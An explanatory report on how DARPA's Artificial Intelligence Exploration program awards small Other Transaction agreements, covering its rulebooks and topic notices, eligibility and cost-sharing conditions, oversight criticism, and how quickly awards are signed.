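# How DARPA's Artificial Intelligence Exploration (AIE) awards work

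## What is AIE, and how do its announcements and topic notices fit together?

Artificial Intelligence Exploration (AIE) is a funding scheme of the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds high-risk research for the US Department of Defense (also called the Department of War since 2025). DARPA's program managers choose problems and pay companies, universities and other outside teams to work on them, and the agency does little research itself. In July 2018, DARPA began using AIE to offer these teams small awards of up to $1 million to test new AI ideas over about 18 months, aiming to sign each agreement within 90 days of announcing the topic.

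These awards were meant to find out quickly, and for little money, whether an idea deserved a larger program. In the launch statement, DARPA's *Accelerating the Exploration of Promising Artificial Intelligence Concepts* (2018), deputy director Peter Highnam spoke of getting researchers on contract quickly "to test the value and feasibility of innovative concepts" and added that successful projects could grow into bigger research programs. DARPA's *Program Announcement for Artificial Intelligence Exploration (AIE)* (2018), the first set of rules for the awards, came out the same day and gave each project's aim as determining feasibility and clarifying "whether the area is ready for increased investment". By that standard, a well-documented negative result is also worth funding, since it saves DARPA from spending much more later.

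DARPA tied AIE to its own account of the history of AI, which it divides into three waves. DARPA's *AI Next Campaign* describes the first wave as rules that experts write by hand, as in tax preparation software, and the second as systems that learn statistical patterns from large data sets, as neural networks do. DARPA hoped the third wave would produce machines that understand context, reason about it and adapt when it changes.

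The "third wave" label mattered in 2018 because DARPA could reject a proposal without further review if it offered no insight into third-wave technology. *DARPA launches artificial intelligence exploration program*, published by Intelligence Community News in August 2022, reprinted that year's description, which still used the phrase. By December 2024, the phrase was gone from the opening summary. An extract on the contracting news site OrangeSlices AI says DARPA is exploring "what the AI science and technologies of the future could be", which is the 2018 sentence without the words "third wave". DARPA had criticized second-wave systems for needing data that cost too much to collect and label, which doesn't describe the large language models of 2024 well. That may be why DARPA removed the words, but this is a guess.

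Before AIE, DARPA's Defense Sciences Office had already built a process called Disruptioneering, in which it issued short notices on single topics and moved quickly from proposal to award. AIE opened this process to every DARPA office and restricted it to AI. In September 2018, two months after AIE launched, DARPA announced AI Next, a campaign of more than $2 billion across new and existing programs, and made AIE one of its components.

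### The rulebook and the topic notice

DARPA runs AIE through two kinds of document. The program announcement sets out the standing rules but contains no research topic and does not invite proposals. An AIE Opportunity is a short notice, issued under those rules, in which DARPA names one topic and asks for proposals on it. An organisation needs a matching Opportunity to apply, and DARPA warned in 2018 that it may disregard any submission made without one.

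The program announcement contains most of the procedural information an applicant needs. The 2018 version opened the competition to any responsible organisation able to do the work, including foreign ones that comply with export-control and security law. It included mandatory templates for a three-volume proposal (technical plan, price, and administrative declarations) and a draft of the agreement that winners would sign. Every award was to be an Other Transaction for prototype, a binding agreement outside the ordinary rules for federal contracts.

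The rules for judging proposals are there too. Scientific and technical merit counts most, then relevance to DARPA's mission, then price. Reviewers judge each proposal against these criteria, without ranking it against other proposals, and mark it "selectable" or "non-selectable". A selectable proposal can still go unfunded, because DARPA committed no fixed sum to any topic and kept the right to choose all, some, one or none of the proposals.

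The Opportunity adds the topic's technical objectives, phase lengths, milestones and deliverables, and a due date at least 30 days after publication.

DARPA's *Artificial Intelligence Mitigations of Emergent Execution (AIMEE)*, posted on 9 October 2019, is a typical case. Attackers can often make a computer system carry out computations its designers never intended. Security researchers call the accidental computers exploited in this way "weird machines". Engineers usually look for them only once a system is complete, and DARPA wanted to know whether AI methods could anticipate them from the design alone. The notice required a formal theory of the phenomenon, case studies that apply it, and an outline of a general algorithm. It set two nine-month phases, with seven milestones between month 1 and month 18. At month 9, teams whose case studies had failed were to report the obstacles they met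 and what they had tried, which fits AIE's aim of testing feasibility.

Proposals were limited to eight pages and were due at noon on 8 November. For almost everything else, the notice refers to the 2019 program announcement: section 3 for the award, 4 for eligibility, 5 for format, 6 for evaluation, and 7 for administrative requirements.

DARPA also seems to have reused text from earlier topic notices. AIMEE's opening sentence gives the field as "machine learning classifier diversity", which has nothing to do with weird machines, and several e-mail links in the document still lead to a mailbox named QEDRML.

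This reuse saves DARPA effort. A program manager with a new question only has to write a few pages about it, and the agency's contracting staff and lawyers settle the terms once per rulebook instead of once per topic. It also helps applicants, who can study the rules, templates and draft agreement before any topic appears and then spend the open window on the science.

This matters a good deal when the window is as short as AIMEE's. DARPA cautioned in the same notice that some steps, such as obtaining a business identification number, can take anywhere from a day to a month, and applicants had only a month in total. The arrangement therefore probably favours organisations that have applied before, since a newcomer who first hears of AIE through an Opportunity has to read two documents and complete the registrations before the deadline.

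### Where the topics come from

Applicants compete to answer DARPA's questions, so it matters who thinks of them, and often that is the program manager. Sergey Bratus of DARPA's Information Innovation Office was the contact for AIMEE and co-wrote two of the four works on weird machines in the notice's first footnote.

The notices cover a wide range of subjects. Those from January 2019 listed by Intelligence Community News covered AI modelled on very small biological systems and interfaces between computers and the nervous system. In *Gamebreaker*, another notice under the 2019 rulebook, DARPA asked teams to measure how evenly matched players are in commercial video games and find the rule changes or new weapons that most upset the balance. A defense planner would like to know which new capability would unbalance a real conflict, and strategy games were an inexpensive substitute for the war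 simulations that DARPA did not yet have.

In 2023 the Information Innovation Office tried a more open way of finding topics. It held two summer workshops on trustworthy AI, called AI Forward, with about 200 participants from companies, universities and government and no observers. The office's director, Kathleen Fisher, described them in DARPA's *AI Forward Recap Q&A* (2023). Applicants answered questions about their background and the ideas they thought most important, and a panel of government AI experts picked 100 for each workshop, the most that the hired facilitators thought they could handle.

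Participants began by sticking around 800 ideas on a wall, many of them overlapping. Small groups then asked what it would take to make an idea work and what might make it impossible, and kept the ones people still wanted to pursue. That left 35, which the groups wrote up as three-page papers and ten-minute videos. The most popular themes were aligning AI systems with human intentions, describing social norms and values formally, and defending against people who use those values as a weapon.

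Fisher said in an October 2023 interview that the papers had helped to inform DARPA's choice of AIE topics and that three topics were on the way, one more than the office had first planned. The interview does not match any paper to a topic, and DARPA also made all the papers available to its program managers for use in developing other programs. Under AIE's rules, anyone who wanted funding, including workshop participants, still had to respond to the Opportunity that followed.

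### Six announcements, and then a gap

DARPA has renewed the AIE program announcement at least five times. The first two digits of each announcement's number are the federal fiscal year, which starts in October, so the number of the December 2024 announcement starts with 25. Each AIE opportunity has the number of its announcement plus a suffix. For example, AIMEE is DARPA-PA-19-03-02.

| Program announcement | Issued | Closing date |
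|---|---|---|
| DARPA-PA-18-02 | 20 July 2018 | 20 July 2019 |
| DARPA-PA-19-03 | 1 August 2019 | 31 July 2020 |
| DARPA-PA-20-02 | 20 August 2020 | 19 August 2021 |
| DARPA-PA-22-02 | 19 August 2022 | not traced |
| DARPA-PA-23-04 | August 2023 | 29 October 2024 |
| DARPA-PA-25-03 | 5 December 2024 | 4 December 2025 |

The 2019, 2022 and 2023 entries are matched by date because they rest on trade press reports that do not show the announcement number. The 2019 report is Intelligence Community News' *DARPA launches AI exploration funding opp*, and the 2023 one is Cooper's *DARPA Releases Program Announcement for AI Exploration Initiative* (2023), which reported the announcement on 23 August. The closing date for 2020 comes from the original notice, DARPA's *Program Announcement for AIE* (2020). It is unclear which announcement covered the following year; DARPA may have extended that one or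 issued another in between. The October 2024 date comes from a notice of 13 September 2024, DARPA's *Program Announcement for Artificial Intelligence Exploration (AIE)* (2024), and suggests that DARPA kept the 2023 announcement open for a couple of months beyond the usual year.

The latest rulebook, DARPA's *Program Announcement for Artificial Intelligence Exploration (AIE)* (2024), closed on 4 December 2025. Granted's *DARPA Artificial Intelligence Exploration (AIE) Program Announcement* contains a copy of the government's contracting record, which shows the original notice, no extension, and an entry that became inactive on 3 January 2026. Web searches on 6 December 2026 found no successor, but they could have missed a recent notice because search indexes can lag by months.

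A year is a long gap between rulebooks for AIE. Where both dates are known, DARPA issued a new rulebook 12, 20 and 37 days after the old one closed. Some caution is needed, because no rulebook has been traced for the year from August 2021, and AIE could have lapsed then and come back. DARPA has marked the AI Next campaign as complete, but no statement that it has ended AIE has been found. As of early December 2026, AIE looks dormant, with no open rulebook under which a team could apply.

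DARPA renewed the parent scheme on 30 September 2025 with its *Program Announcement for Disruptioneering* (2025), and has since used it to invite proposals on high-assurance AI systems, a topic that would have fit AIE. This appears to be the competition described in Military & Aerospace Electronics' *DARPA seeks high-assurance artificial intelligence proposals under CLARA program*, which took proposals until 17 April 2026. DARPA can therefore still fund short AI projects in much the same way, even though AIE's own program announcement has closed.

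University researchers also have a newer route, AI Forge, which DARPA and the US National Science Foundation launched on 1 June 2026. It covers research on making AI systems understandable to people, keeping them under control, and hardening them against deliberate attack. The launch statement, DARPA's *AI Forge* (2026), does not mention AIE. The two differ in who runs the competition and who can apply, as AI Forge is for US universities, including the military academies. In its request for information, *AI Forge Program* (2026), DARPA envisaged projects of up to a year costing from $750,000 to $3 million or more, with the results preferably under open-source licences.

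Riverside Research, an outside organisation, collects the submissions. A governing council selects the winners after a pitch day, and Riverside Research then signs subcontracts with them. GovSignals, which operates the program's online platform, says in *About AI Forge* that the first cycle capped budgets at $1.5 million and that new calls should follow about every six months. The first cycle had closed by late August 2026.

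## What is an Other Transaction, and who can receive one?

An Other Transaction (OT) is a legally binding agreement that is not a procurement contract, a grant or a cooperative agreement, the three instruments a US agency normally uses to pay for outside work. With a procurement contract, the agency buys goods or services for its own use under the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), the rulebook for ordinary government contracts. With a grant, it supports work that serves a public purpose and mostly leaves the recipient alone. A cooperative agreement is much like a grant, except that the agency takes a substantial part in the work. The rules for these three instruments don't automatically apply to an OT, so the agency and the recipient have to settle most of the terms themselves.

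DARPA has had the power to use Other Transactions since 1989, according to MITRE's *Expanding Other Transaction Authority* (2026). At first this power was temporary and covered only research. Congress later made it permanent, extended it to the whole defense department, and added prototypes and production. AIE relies on the prototype authority, which appears in DARPA's 2018 rulebook as 10 U.S.C. § 2371b. Congress has since renumbered it § 4022.

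The legal meaning of "prototype" extends well beyond physical machines. *Authority of the Department of Defense to carry out certain prototype projects*, a section of the U.S. Code, lists proofs of concept, models, business processes, pilots, new military uses of commercial technology, and reverse engineering to deal with obsolete parts. Congress added that list in December 2022, but DARPA had adopted a similarly broad one for AIE in 2018. This allowed the agency to request a formal theory of weird machines in AIMEE and pay for it as a prototype project. The work must also be "directly relevant" to making defense personnel more effective or to improving equipment that the department uses or plans to acquire. Almost any topic DARPA chooses can probably meet that test.

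### Which rules fall away, and which remain

OTs fall outside the FAR, the defense department's supplement to it, and the regulations for grants and cooperative agreements. They are also exempt from the cost accounting standards, which prescribe how a contractor measures its costs and divides them among its government contracts. Companies that sell mainly to private customers rarely keep their books that way. Having to build a special accounting system is one reason they find the department an unattractive customer, according to *Other Transaction Agreements* (2025), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress.

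Some differences are small and practical. For instance, AIE's 30-day minimum response time for proposals is possible only because the FAR's 45-day rule doesn't apply. Others change the parties' rights. The government can end a standard contract unilaterally and the contractor generally can't, but defense officials told GAO that some OTs let the contractor withdraw without the government's consent.

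When awarding an Other Transaction, DARPA must still use competition "to the maximum extent practicable", and the federal law on procurement ethics applies as it would to an ordinary purchase. Performers, DARPA's word for the organisations that hold awards, must still follow export-control law, get approval for research on people or animals, and protect sensitive unclassified information.

The list has probably grown since 2018. In its September 2025 rulebook for Disruptioneering, AIE's parent scheme, DARPA requires every applicant to declare whether it uses certain banned telecommunications and video surveillance equipment. The ban covers an organisation's own systems, even those unrelated to the project.

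An OT that pays more than $5 million must normally include a clause that lets the head of GAO examine the performer's records. The law does not require this clause in AIE awards, which are capped at $1 million.

Unsuccessful bidders also have fewer ways to protest. A company that loses an ordinary contract can protest to GAO or the US Court of Federal Claims, but Congress never set up such a process for OTs, so the two bodies have decided for themselves which OT protests to hear. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024), GAO will generally consider only whether the agency should have used an OT at all, with a few exceptions. The court takes cases connected with a procurement, and in 2024 it accepted one because the OT could lead to a production contract. A rejected AIE applicant could try the same argument, since DARPA left room for later production, but AIE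 awards fund feasibility studies, which are far from production.

### The four conditions

DARPA can't sign a prototype OT with just anyone. Congress requires the project to meet at least one of four conditions:

- At least one nontraditional defense contractor or nonprofit research institution participates "to a significant extent".
- All significant participants outside the federal government are small businesses or nontraditional defense contractors.
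- Sources other than the federal government pay at least one-third of the project's total cost.
- The agency's senior procurement executive finds in writing that exceptional circumstances justify the arrangement, because an ordinary contract would not allow it or because it would bring in new suppliers.

These conditions have not changed since AIE began. The wording is the same in PolicyRisk's *Authority of the Department of Defense to Carry Out Certain Prototype Projects*, a copy of the law updated in September 2026, and in 2025 Congress changed only the spelling of "Under Secretary" in the section. DARPA's paraphrase in the 2025 Disruptioneering rulebook is slightly looser because it adds nonprofit research institutions to the law's second condition. This probably makes little difference, since a team with a university in a significant role already meets the first.

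A "nontraditional defense contractor" is any entity that, for at least a year before the department sought proposals, did not perform a defense contract or subcontract under the full cost accounting standards. It can be any size or nationality, and it doesn't have to be new. GAO counts Microsoft as nontraditional, with $1.7 billion in OT obligations (money the department has committed to pay) between fiscal years 2021 and 2024.

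The category will soon grow, if it hasn't already. The defense act for fiscal year 2026 raises the threshold for full coverage from $50 million to $100 million and gives regulators 180 days to implement the change, according to Crowell & Moring's *The FY 2026 National Defense Authorization Act*. Dan Ramish, interviewed in Federal News Network's *A sweeping NDAA change could strip away decades of cost rules* (2025), expects fewer companies to fall under the full standards. Companies that leave full coverage and stay out of it for a year will be able to receive an OT without sharing the cost.

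A university that is a nonprofit meets the first condition by itself and does not have to share the project's cost. A start-up that has not held large defense contracts also qualifies, alone or with other small firms.

A large defense contractor bidding alone faces stricter conditions. Lockheed Martin, which GAO classes as traditional, would have to find a third of the cost from non-federal sources or obtain the written finding of exceptional circumstances. The written finding hardly seems worth the effort for a project of AIE's size. The Army used cost sharing to meet the legal test for a bigger project, the Precision Strike Missile, which it is developing with a traditional contractor.

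If the same contractor brings in a start-up with a significant role, it may not have to share the cost. DARPA expects the price proposal to explain why the start-up's work is "critical to the technical success of the project". Suppose the team wants to test a new way for drones to recognise vehicles. The case is strong if the start-up invented the method, but weak if it only labels images, which many other firms could do. The law does not set a minimum share of the money for the nontraditional partner, so the large contractor could still keep most of the award.

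An applicant that owes a cost share would need to contribute $300,000 to a $900,000 project. It could do so with cash, unpaid labour, materials, the lease value of equipment, or intellectual property, but only if that property has an established market price. DARPA does not accept profit that the company chose not to charge, or facilities whose cost is already in the company's overhead rates.

Earlier spending generally doesn't count either. A company can't count $300,000 it spent on the idea last year, for example. However, an official may accept costs from the negotiation period if the company incurred them in anticipation of the agreement and had good reason not to wait.

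### Government laboratories, federal research centers and foreign bidders

Meeting one of the four conditions makes an OT lawful, but DARPA also restricts who may propose. The tightest limits are on federally funded research and development centers, which outside organisations run for a government sponsor under long-term agreements. Under the 2018 AIE rules, such a center could not join a proposal, even as a subcontractor, unless it clearly showed that the private sector could not do the work. It also needed a letter from its sponsor citing the authority that allowed it to compete with industry.

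Government laboratories and military colleges similarly had to identify a specific law that allowed them to propose. DARPA warned that the statute on cooperative research agreements with outside partners, which many laboratories might cite, was not enough. The proposer had to prove that every team member was eligible. In Disruptioneering, DARPA now sets these rules in each topic notice, so a laboratory has to check each one.

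A firm that provides technical or administrative support to any DARPA office can't also do research for the agency without approval. If a team doesn't disclose such a tie, DARPA may reject its proposal before reviewing the science.

Foreign organisations and individuals can apply too, and the 2018 rules did not require them to have an American partner. But export controls may limit what technical information a foreign team can receive or send home.

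### The model agreement

AIE applicants start from the rulebook's draft agreement, the model OT, although GAO describes OTs as starting from a "blank sheet of paper". They must read the draft before they apply and can suggest edits in tracked changes with their proposal. If they suggest none, DARPA assumes they accept the terms in principle. DARPA can refuse any edits, and it can drop the proposal if the two sides fail to agree within a reasonable time.

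Under the intellectual property terms, the performer generally owns the data and software it develops and can use them commercially unless export controls or secrecy rules forbid it. The government gets a license to use them, and the scope of that license is negotiable.

However, when reviewers judge a project's relevance to DARPA's mission, they consider whether the proposed restrictions would significantly hinder the government in using the technology. A company that offers a very narrow license may therefore weaken its bid.

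A team's freedom to publish depends on the kind of research it does. Under a long-standing federal policy, the government leaves "fundamental research" as free of restrictions as possible. This means basic and applied research that scientists ordinarily publish and share. For other work, DARPA may require the team to get its permission before publishing anything. It will require this when the results would probably reveal how military systems perform, or disclose manufacturing technology that is unique and critical to defense. Applicants state which kind of research they think their project is, but the government decides.

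Restrictions on publishing matter most to universities, where students and junior researchers need to publish. A university can sometimes stay free to publish by working as a subcontractor, since its part may count as fundamental research even when the main project is restricted. The lead company has to argue for this in the proposal.

At least in Disruptioneering, DARPA now assesses the senior and key researchers for signs of undue foreign influence before signing an award for fundamental research. This assessment is separate from the scientific review, so a team could pass that review on merit and still raise concerns in this one.

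### The oversight debate

OTs used to be a niche instrument. GAO found that the department committed $1.8 billion through prototype and production OTs in fiscal year 2016, and more than $18 billion in 2024. An AIE award is limited to $1 million, about 1/18,000 of the 2024 total. Criticism has come with this growth, but it concerns defense OTs in general, and much of it is based on weapons programs that have little in common with a small AI study.

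The main complaint about OTs is that nobody can tell whether they do what Congress wanted, which was partly to attract companies that don't usually work for the military. Between fiscal years 2021 and 2024, about 94% of OT obligations went to agreements that recorded significant participation by a nontraditional contractor, but the department doesn't know how much of that $59 billion the nontraditional companies received. The percentage would be the same if most of the money had gone to large contractors with a small but critical partner, as in the drone example.

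In four groups of companies that GAO examined, nontraditional firms led about 50 to 60% of projects. But among the 18 weapon projects in its sample, most lead contractors were traditional. The Congressional Research Service also reports that critics accuse officials of giving OTs to large contractors partly to avoid the paperwork and scrutiny of ordinary contracts.

Half of the prototype money goes through consortia, groups of organisations whose managers distribute awards to members, which makes the recipients harder to trace. AIE avoids this problem because DARPA deals directly with the organisations that submit proposals.

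The department's records on results are worse. In its report to Congress for fiscal year 2023, it listed 48 standard production contracts that had grown out of prototype OTs, but GAO found that only seven fit that description. Officials said they had accidentally left a field out of the data request, and they restored it the following year. Better tracking is possible, since the department's Defense Innovation Unit could report that 62 of its 450 prototype OTs, about 14%, had led to production by 2023.

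The Congressional Research Service had already warned in *Department of Defense Use of Other Transaction Authority* (2019) that the department lacked authoritative data for evaluating OTs. That same year, GAO reported that a DARPA official had awarded a $7.8 million OT without the required higher-level review, although a later check found nothing wrong with the award itself.

In 2025, GAO recommended that the department track the standard production contracts that follow from prototype OTs and report accurately which consortium members do the work. The department agreed with both recommendations, but GAO lists them as open. Officials said that OTs are often faster to award and are better at attracting specialist firms, but conceded that a well-written agreement "cannot compensate for a poorly planned acquisition".

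Of the criticisms of OTs, weak transparency applies most directly to AIE. A related section of the U.S. Code exempts certain information about OTs from freedom-of-information requests for five years, more than three times the length of an AIE project. The fear of overpaying for weapons applies much less, because AIE awards are small and DARPA fixes the payments in advance.

In April 2025 President Trump ordered the department to prefer OTs for its acquisitions, but Gledhill (2026), in *The Pentagon Has Gone Too Far In Using Other Transaction Authority (OTA)*, urges Congress to narrow the authority before it produces a generation of wasteful weapons programs. Disruptioneering relies on the same section of law as AIE, so a change aimed at missiles and satellites could also affect DARPA's small research awards unless Congress exempted them.

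## How does DARPA try to sign an award within 90 days, and does it succeed?

DARPA tries to sign within 90 days by settling most of the terms before anyone applies, which leaves less to negotiate afterwards. An award to Iowa State University started 84 days after the topic notice, so DARPA appears to have met the target at least once, but it is unclear how often it does.

DARPA counts the 90 days from the date it posts the notice on the government's contracting website. Its early wording suggested something more ambitious. In the 2018 rulebook, DARPA said AIE would take it "from idea inception to exploration in fewer than 90 days", and C4ISRNET, a defense technology news site, quoted the same phrase from the August 2019 posting. But a footnote in the 2025 rulebook for Disruptioneering, AIE's parent scheme, defines "idea inception" as the date of posting.

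By that date, the program manager has already picked the topic and written the notice. That work can take months, as it did for the topics informed by the 2023 AI Forward workshops. The 90 days cover only the competition, so a researcher who suggests an idea to a program manager could wait much longer for any money.

### From posting to signature

The 30-day minimum for applications leaves DARPA at most 60 days to check the proposals, review them, choose the winners and agree terms.

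The dates of six topics show how DARPA divides the time in practice. The first AIE topic, DARPA's *Automating Scientific Knowledge Extraction (ASKE)* (2018), sought software that could build and update scientific models by reading existing code and papers. C4ISRNET's *DARPA wants an AI system that can basically make sense of everything* (2018) gives ASKE's posting date. DARPA's *Artificial Intelligence Research Associate (AIRA)* (2018) concerned AI as a partner in scientific discovery. DARPA's *Microscale Bio-mimetic Robust Artificial Intelligence Networks (µBRAIN)* was about the nervous systems of tiny flying insects, and DARPA's *Reduction of Entropy for Probabilistic Organization (REPO)* was about tools for making sense of old engineering files. Intelligence Community News' *DARPA seeks proposals for GAILA program* covers a topic on language acquisition. The sixth is AIMEE, the weird-machines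 topic.

| Topic | Posted | Proposals due | Days to apply | Start or signing deadline | Days after proposals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASKE | 17 August 2018 | 17 September 2018 | 31 | 1 November 2018 (planned start) | 45 |
| AIRA | 28 September 2018 | 29 October 2018 | 31 | 21 December 2018 (start of one award) | 53 |
| µBRAIN | 4 January 2019 | 4 February 2019 | 31 | 3 April 2019 (signing deadline) | 58 |
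| GAILA | 28 March 2019 | 26 April 2019 | 29 | not traced | – |
| AIMEE | 9 October 2019 | 8 November 2019 | 30 | not traced | – |
| REPO | 8 September 2020 | 7 October 2020 | 29 | 4 December 2020 (signing deadline) | 58 |

Applicants got 29 to 31 days every time, so DARPA seems to treat the minimum as the normal period. GAILA applicants got one day less than the 2018 minimum, unless the day of posting counts. Under the 90-day limit, giving applicants more time would leave less for DARPA's reviewers and contracting staff.

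During that month, a team has to prepare all three volumes of its proposal, including a description of each task, a price spreadsheet and a list of any restrictions it wants to place on its data. A team that applies online uploads everything as one zip file, and the proposal isn't submitted until the team presses "Finalize". DARPA warned that it might not answer questions sent in the last seven days, so teams have only about three weeks to ask them.

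DARPA then checks whether each proposal follows the rules. It can reject a proposal without scientific review if the idea is off topic, the team is ineligible, the format is wrong, or the proposal gives too little information to judge its claims. It can do the same if the team has already finished the research or if any government agency has already decided to fund it.

Reviewers next write the strengths and weaknesses of each remaining proposal. They may consult outside experts who have signed confidentiality agreements. DARPA says it intends to review proposals as soon as possible after they arrive. It can start before the deadline because reviewers don't compare proposals at this stage, but teams have only a month to write, so most proposals will probably arrive close to the deadline.

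DARPA e-mails the winners to say that it has selected their proposals, subject to negotiation. If it selects only part of a proposal, DARPA and the applicant may have to rework the plan and the price. The 2018 rules also let DARPA make an award without discussing the proposal with the applicant.

### What reviewers look for

The most important of the three criteria is scientific and technical merit. Reviewers ask whether the approach is new and feasible, and whether the team has the right expertise and has identified and planned for the main risks. The second criterion is relevance to DARPA's mission, which is to create and prevent strategic surprise.

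Price comes third. DARPA mainly checks whether it is reasonable, and can compare it with rival bids, past prices or the government's own estimate. DARPA can also reject a proposal for a very low price, because it may conclude that the team doesn't understand the work.

A proposal is "selectable" if its strengths outweigh its weaknesses and it has no accumulated weaknesses "that would require extensive negotiations and/or a resubmitted proposal". The second condition helps DARPA meet its 90-day target. In a slower competition, DARPA might spend a few months helping a team with a brilliant idea fix a muddled budget and a vague list of tasks. In AIE, those faults can keep the proposal from being selectable, so teams have good reason to submit something DARPA could sign almost as it stands.

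DARPA defined a "non-selectable" proposal as one whose weaknesses outweigh its strengths and which also needs extensive negotiation. Read literally, neither this definition nor the one for "selectable" covers a strong proposal that needs extensive negotiation. DARPA presumably turns such proposals down, but the wording leaves it some discretion.

Because the money for each topic is limited, DARPA may also have to choose among selectable proposals. Under the 2018 rules, the award goes to the proposal "most advantageous to the Government", which would be hard to decide without comparing proposals, so the comparison seems to come after the scientific review, when DARPA decides how to spend the money. In the 2025 Disruptioneering rules, DARPA dropped that phrase and says that awards go to selectable proposals, though it still warns that some will go unfunded.

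DARPA revised the review section and the template for the technical volume on 30 August 2018, while ASKE was open. Applicants had 18 days left to move their drafts to the new template, which was mandatory. DARPA's notice doesn't explain the changes, but the 2025 Disruptioneering rules define "selectable" and "non-selectable" in almost the same way.

### Where the time savings come from

The exemption from the FAR's 45-day response period is the easiest time saving to measure. It gives DARPA 60 days to sign an award after the response deadline, instead of 45.

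Templates also save time because the applicant drafts much of the agreement while writing the proposal, so the two sides only have to correct that draft. When they sign, DARPA attaches the proposal's task descriptions, schedule of milestones and payments, and data-rights claims to the agreement.

A short technical volume also helps the reviewers. The 2023 rulebook limited it to eight pages, as did µBRAIN and REPO. In REPO, those pages included the cover sheet and all the figures. The limit saved applicants less work than it seems to, because REPO's task descriptions did not count toward it and the administrative volume had no page limit under the 2023 rules.

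The model OT removes much of the usual legal work. Applicants send any edits to it with their proposals, so DARPA knows from the start which teams are likely to sign quickly. Under the rules, edits don't lower a proposal's score, but a team that rewrites several clauses gives DARPA's lawyers more to do within the same 60 days.

Fixed prices shorten negotiations. DARPA pays a set sum for each completed milestone, so the two sides don't need to agree on how to count and reimburse the team's actual costs. They still have to agree on the sum, and applicants must break it down into costs such as labour, materials and travel.

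It is hard to know how much of the speed comes from using an OT. DARPA's Microsystems Technology Office has offered ordinary cost-reimbursement contracts of up to $2 million within 30 days of selection, according to a summary of the office's general call for proposals that DARPA listed alongside the 2023 AIE rules. Applicants had to accept preset terms on matters such as data rights and fees. The comparison with AIE is rough because those 30 days don't include the scientific review. Still, it suggests that preset terms save considerable time under any legal instrument, and that the OT's clearest contribution is the shorter application period.

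### The signing deadline

In July 2018, DARPA said that "Awards will be made within 90 days". It kept the right to drop a proposal if the two sides failed to agree within "a reasonable time", but it set no cut-off date. ASKE, a month later, didn't set one either.

By January 2019, DARPA had added a signing deadline. In the µBRAIN notice, DARPA reserved the right to end negotiations if both sides had not signed by 3 April, which was day 89. The REPO notice included the same clause, with a deadline on day 87.

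By December 2024, DARPA's promise had become weaker. The extract from that year's rulebook published on OrangeSlices AI describes awards within 90 days of posting as "DARPA's intent". The rulebook now also included the right to stop negotiating and required each notice to give a signing deadline no more than 90 calendar days after posting, which made the deadline firmer for applicants.

This cut-off moves much of the risk of delay to the applicant. If the agreement isn't signed in time, the team can lose the award and the work it put into the proposal, whereas with only a target, it would still get its money after a late signature. DARPA can end the talks whatever caused the delay, even if a university returns the agreement on day 80 and DARPA's contracting staff then take two weeks to sign it.

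DARPA doesn't have to use this right, and if it wants the project it has good reason to sign a few days late. But the applicant can't count on that, so its bargaining position weakens as the deadline approaches. A start-up that objects to a data-rights clause on day 85 risks losing the whole award. The 2018 rules also asked applicants to keep their proposals valid for 365 days so that DARPA could decide later whether to fund the second phase, yet DARPA soon gained the right to walk away after about three months.

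The deadline is probably hardest to meet for organisations where several offices must approve an agreement, as in many universities. Newcomers must also register in the government's contractor database before DARPA can sign, which took an average of seven to ten business days in 2018.

The deadline also has some advantages for applicants. It gives DARPA's own lawyers and contracting staff a reason to finish, and a small company that is keeping engineers free for the project may prefer a quick refusal to months of waiting.

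### Evidence from actual awards

DARPA posted the AIRA notice on 28 September 2018, and Govly's *AI Research Contract Awarded to Iowa State University* lists an award under that topic with a start date of 21 December, 84 days later and within the 90-day target. The page calls the award a contract, but the award number matches the pattern in DARPA's model OT for AIE, so it is very likely an AIE agreement.

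DARPA's launch statement set the goal of a start date within three months of announcing a topic, and Iowa State's award met that goal with about a week to spare. The start date doesn't prove when the two sides signed, although they would normally sign before work begins.

One award isn't enough to tell how often DARPA meets the target. AIRA was only the second AIE topic, and a new scheme may get more attention from contracting staff than one that has run for years. Other AIRA teams could also have started later. The ASKE date in the table, 76 days after posting, is weaker evidence still, because DARPA gave it to applicants for planning before receiving their proposals. The µBRAIN and REPO dates are deadlines, so they don't show when anyone signed.

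A fuller test would use federal spending records or audits to compare every topic's posting date with the signature dates of all its awards. Even this could overstate DARPA's success. If DARPA selected ten proposals, signed seven agreements in time and dropped the other three on day 90, all seven awards in the spending records would be on time, although three of the ten negotiations had failed. A fair assessment would also need to include how many selected teams never signed, and why.

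### Two sister schemes with 120 days

DARPA allows itself 120 days to sign an award in two similar schemes, Disruptioneering and the one described in DARPA's *Microsystems Exploration* (2024), which covered fields such as photonics, quantum computing and hardware security.

| | AIE | Microsystems Exploration | Disruptioneering (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target from posting to award | 90 days | 120 days | under 120 days |
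| Notice stays open for | at least 30 days | at most 60 days | at most 60 days |
| Left for review and negotiation | at most 60 days | at least 60 days | about 60 days or more |
| Maximum award | $1 million | $2 million | set in each notice |
| Expected maximum length | 18 months | 24 months | set in each notice |

AIE's rules guarantee applicants a minimum period, whereas the other two schemes set a maximum. This protects DARPA's staff, who get about 60 days however long the notice stays open. They had 58 days in µBRAIN and REPO. DARPA probably needs about two months for review and negotiation in any of these schemes, so most of the extra 30 days can go to applicants.

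DARPA can also use the extra time for steps that would be hard to fit into AIE. Under Disruptioneering, it may ask for a short abstract first, so a team can learn whether its idea is relevant before writing a full proposal. For some topics, DARPA may accept classified proposals, which AIE's 2018 rules did not allow, though it warns that these awards can take longer. The check for undue foreign influence may also account for some of the time.

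Microsystems Exploration was stricter in other respects. DARPA excluded government laboratories and federally funded research centers, and asked applicants to justify any substantive edit to the model agreement. A spreadsheet calculated the milestone payments automatically, so a milestone due in month three was worth the budget for the first three months. The timetable was longer, but DARPA could still end negotiations if the two sides had not signed by day 120.

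For the Disruptioneering topic on high-assurance AI, DARPA capped awards at $2 million across both phases, including any cost share. A team with a suitable idea could receive up to twice the AIE maximum, but might wait up to a month longer for a signature. The rulebook behind that topic was due to close on 29 September 2026, and the one for Microsystems Exploration closed in October 2025, so DARPA would need to renew them before posting new topics under either scheme.

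## What do the $1 million and the 18 months pay for?

After both sides sign, the work runs in two phases. Phase 1, the "base", is a feasibility study. In Phase 2, the "option", the team builds a proof of concept, something that shows the idea working.

In the 2018 rulebook, DARPA expected Phase 1 to take 3 to 9 months and Phase 2 to take 9 to 15, with a limit of 18 months in total. It could fund both phases at the outset, or fund Phase 1 alone and decide about Phase 2 later. That decision depends on the Phase 1 results and on DARPA's budget, so a team can do everything it promised and still not get Phase 2 funding. Proposals are valid for 365 days, which keeps the team's Phase 2 offer open in the meantime.

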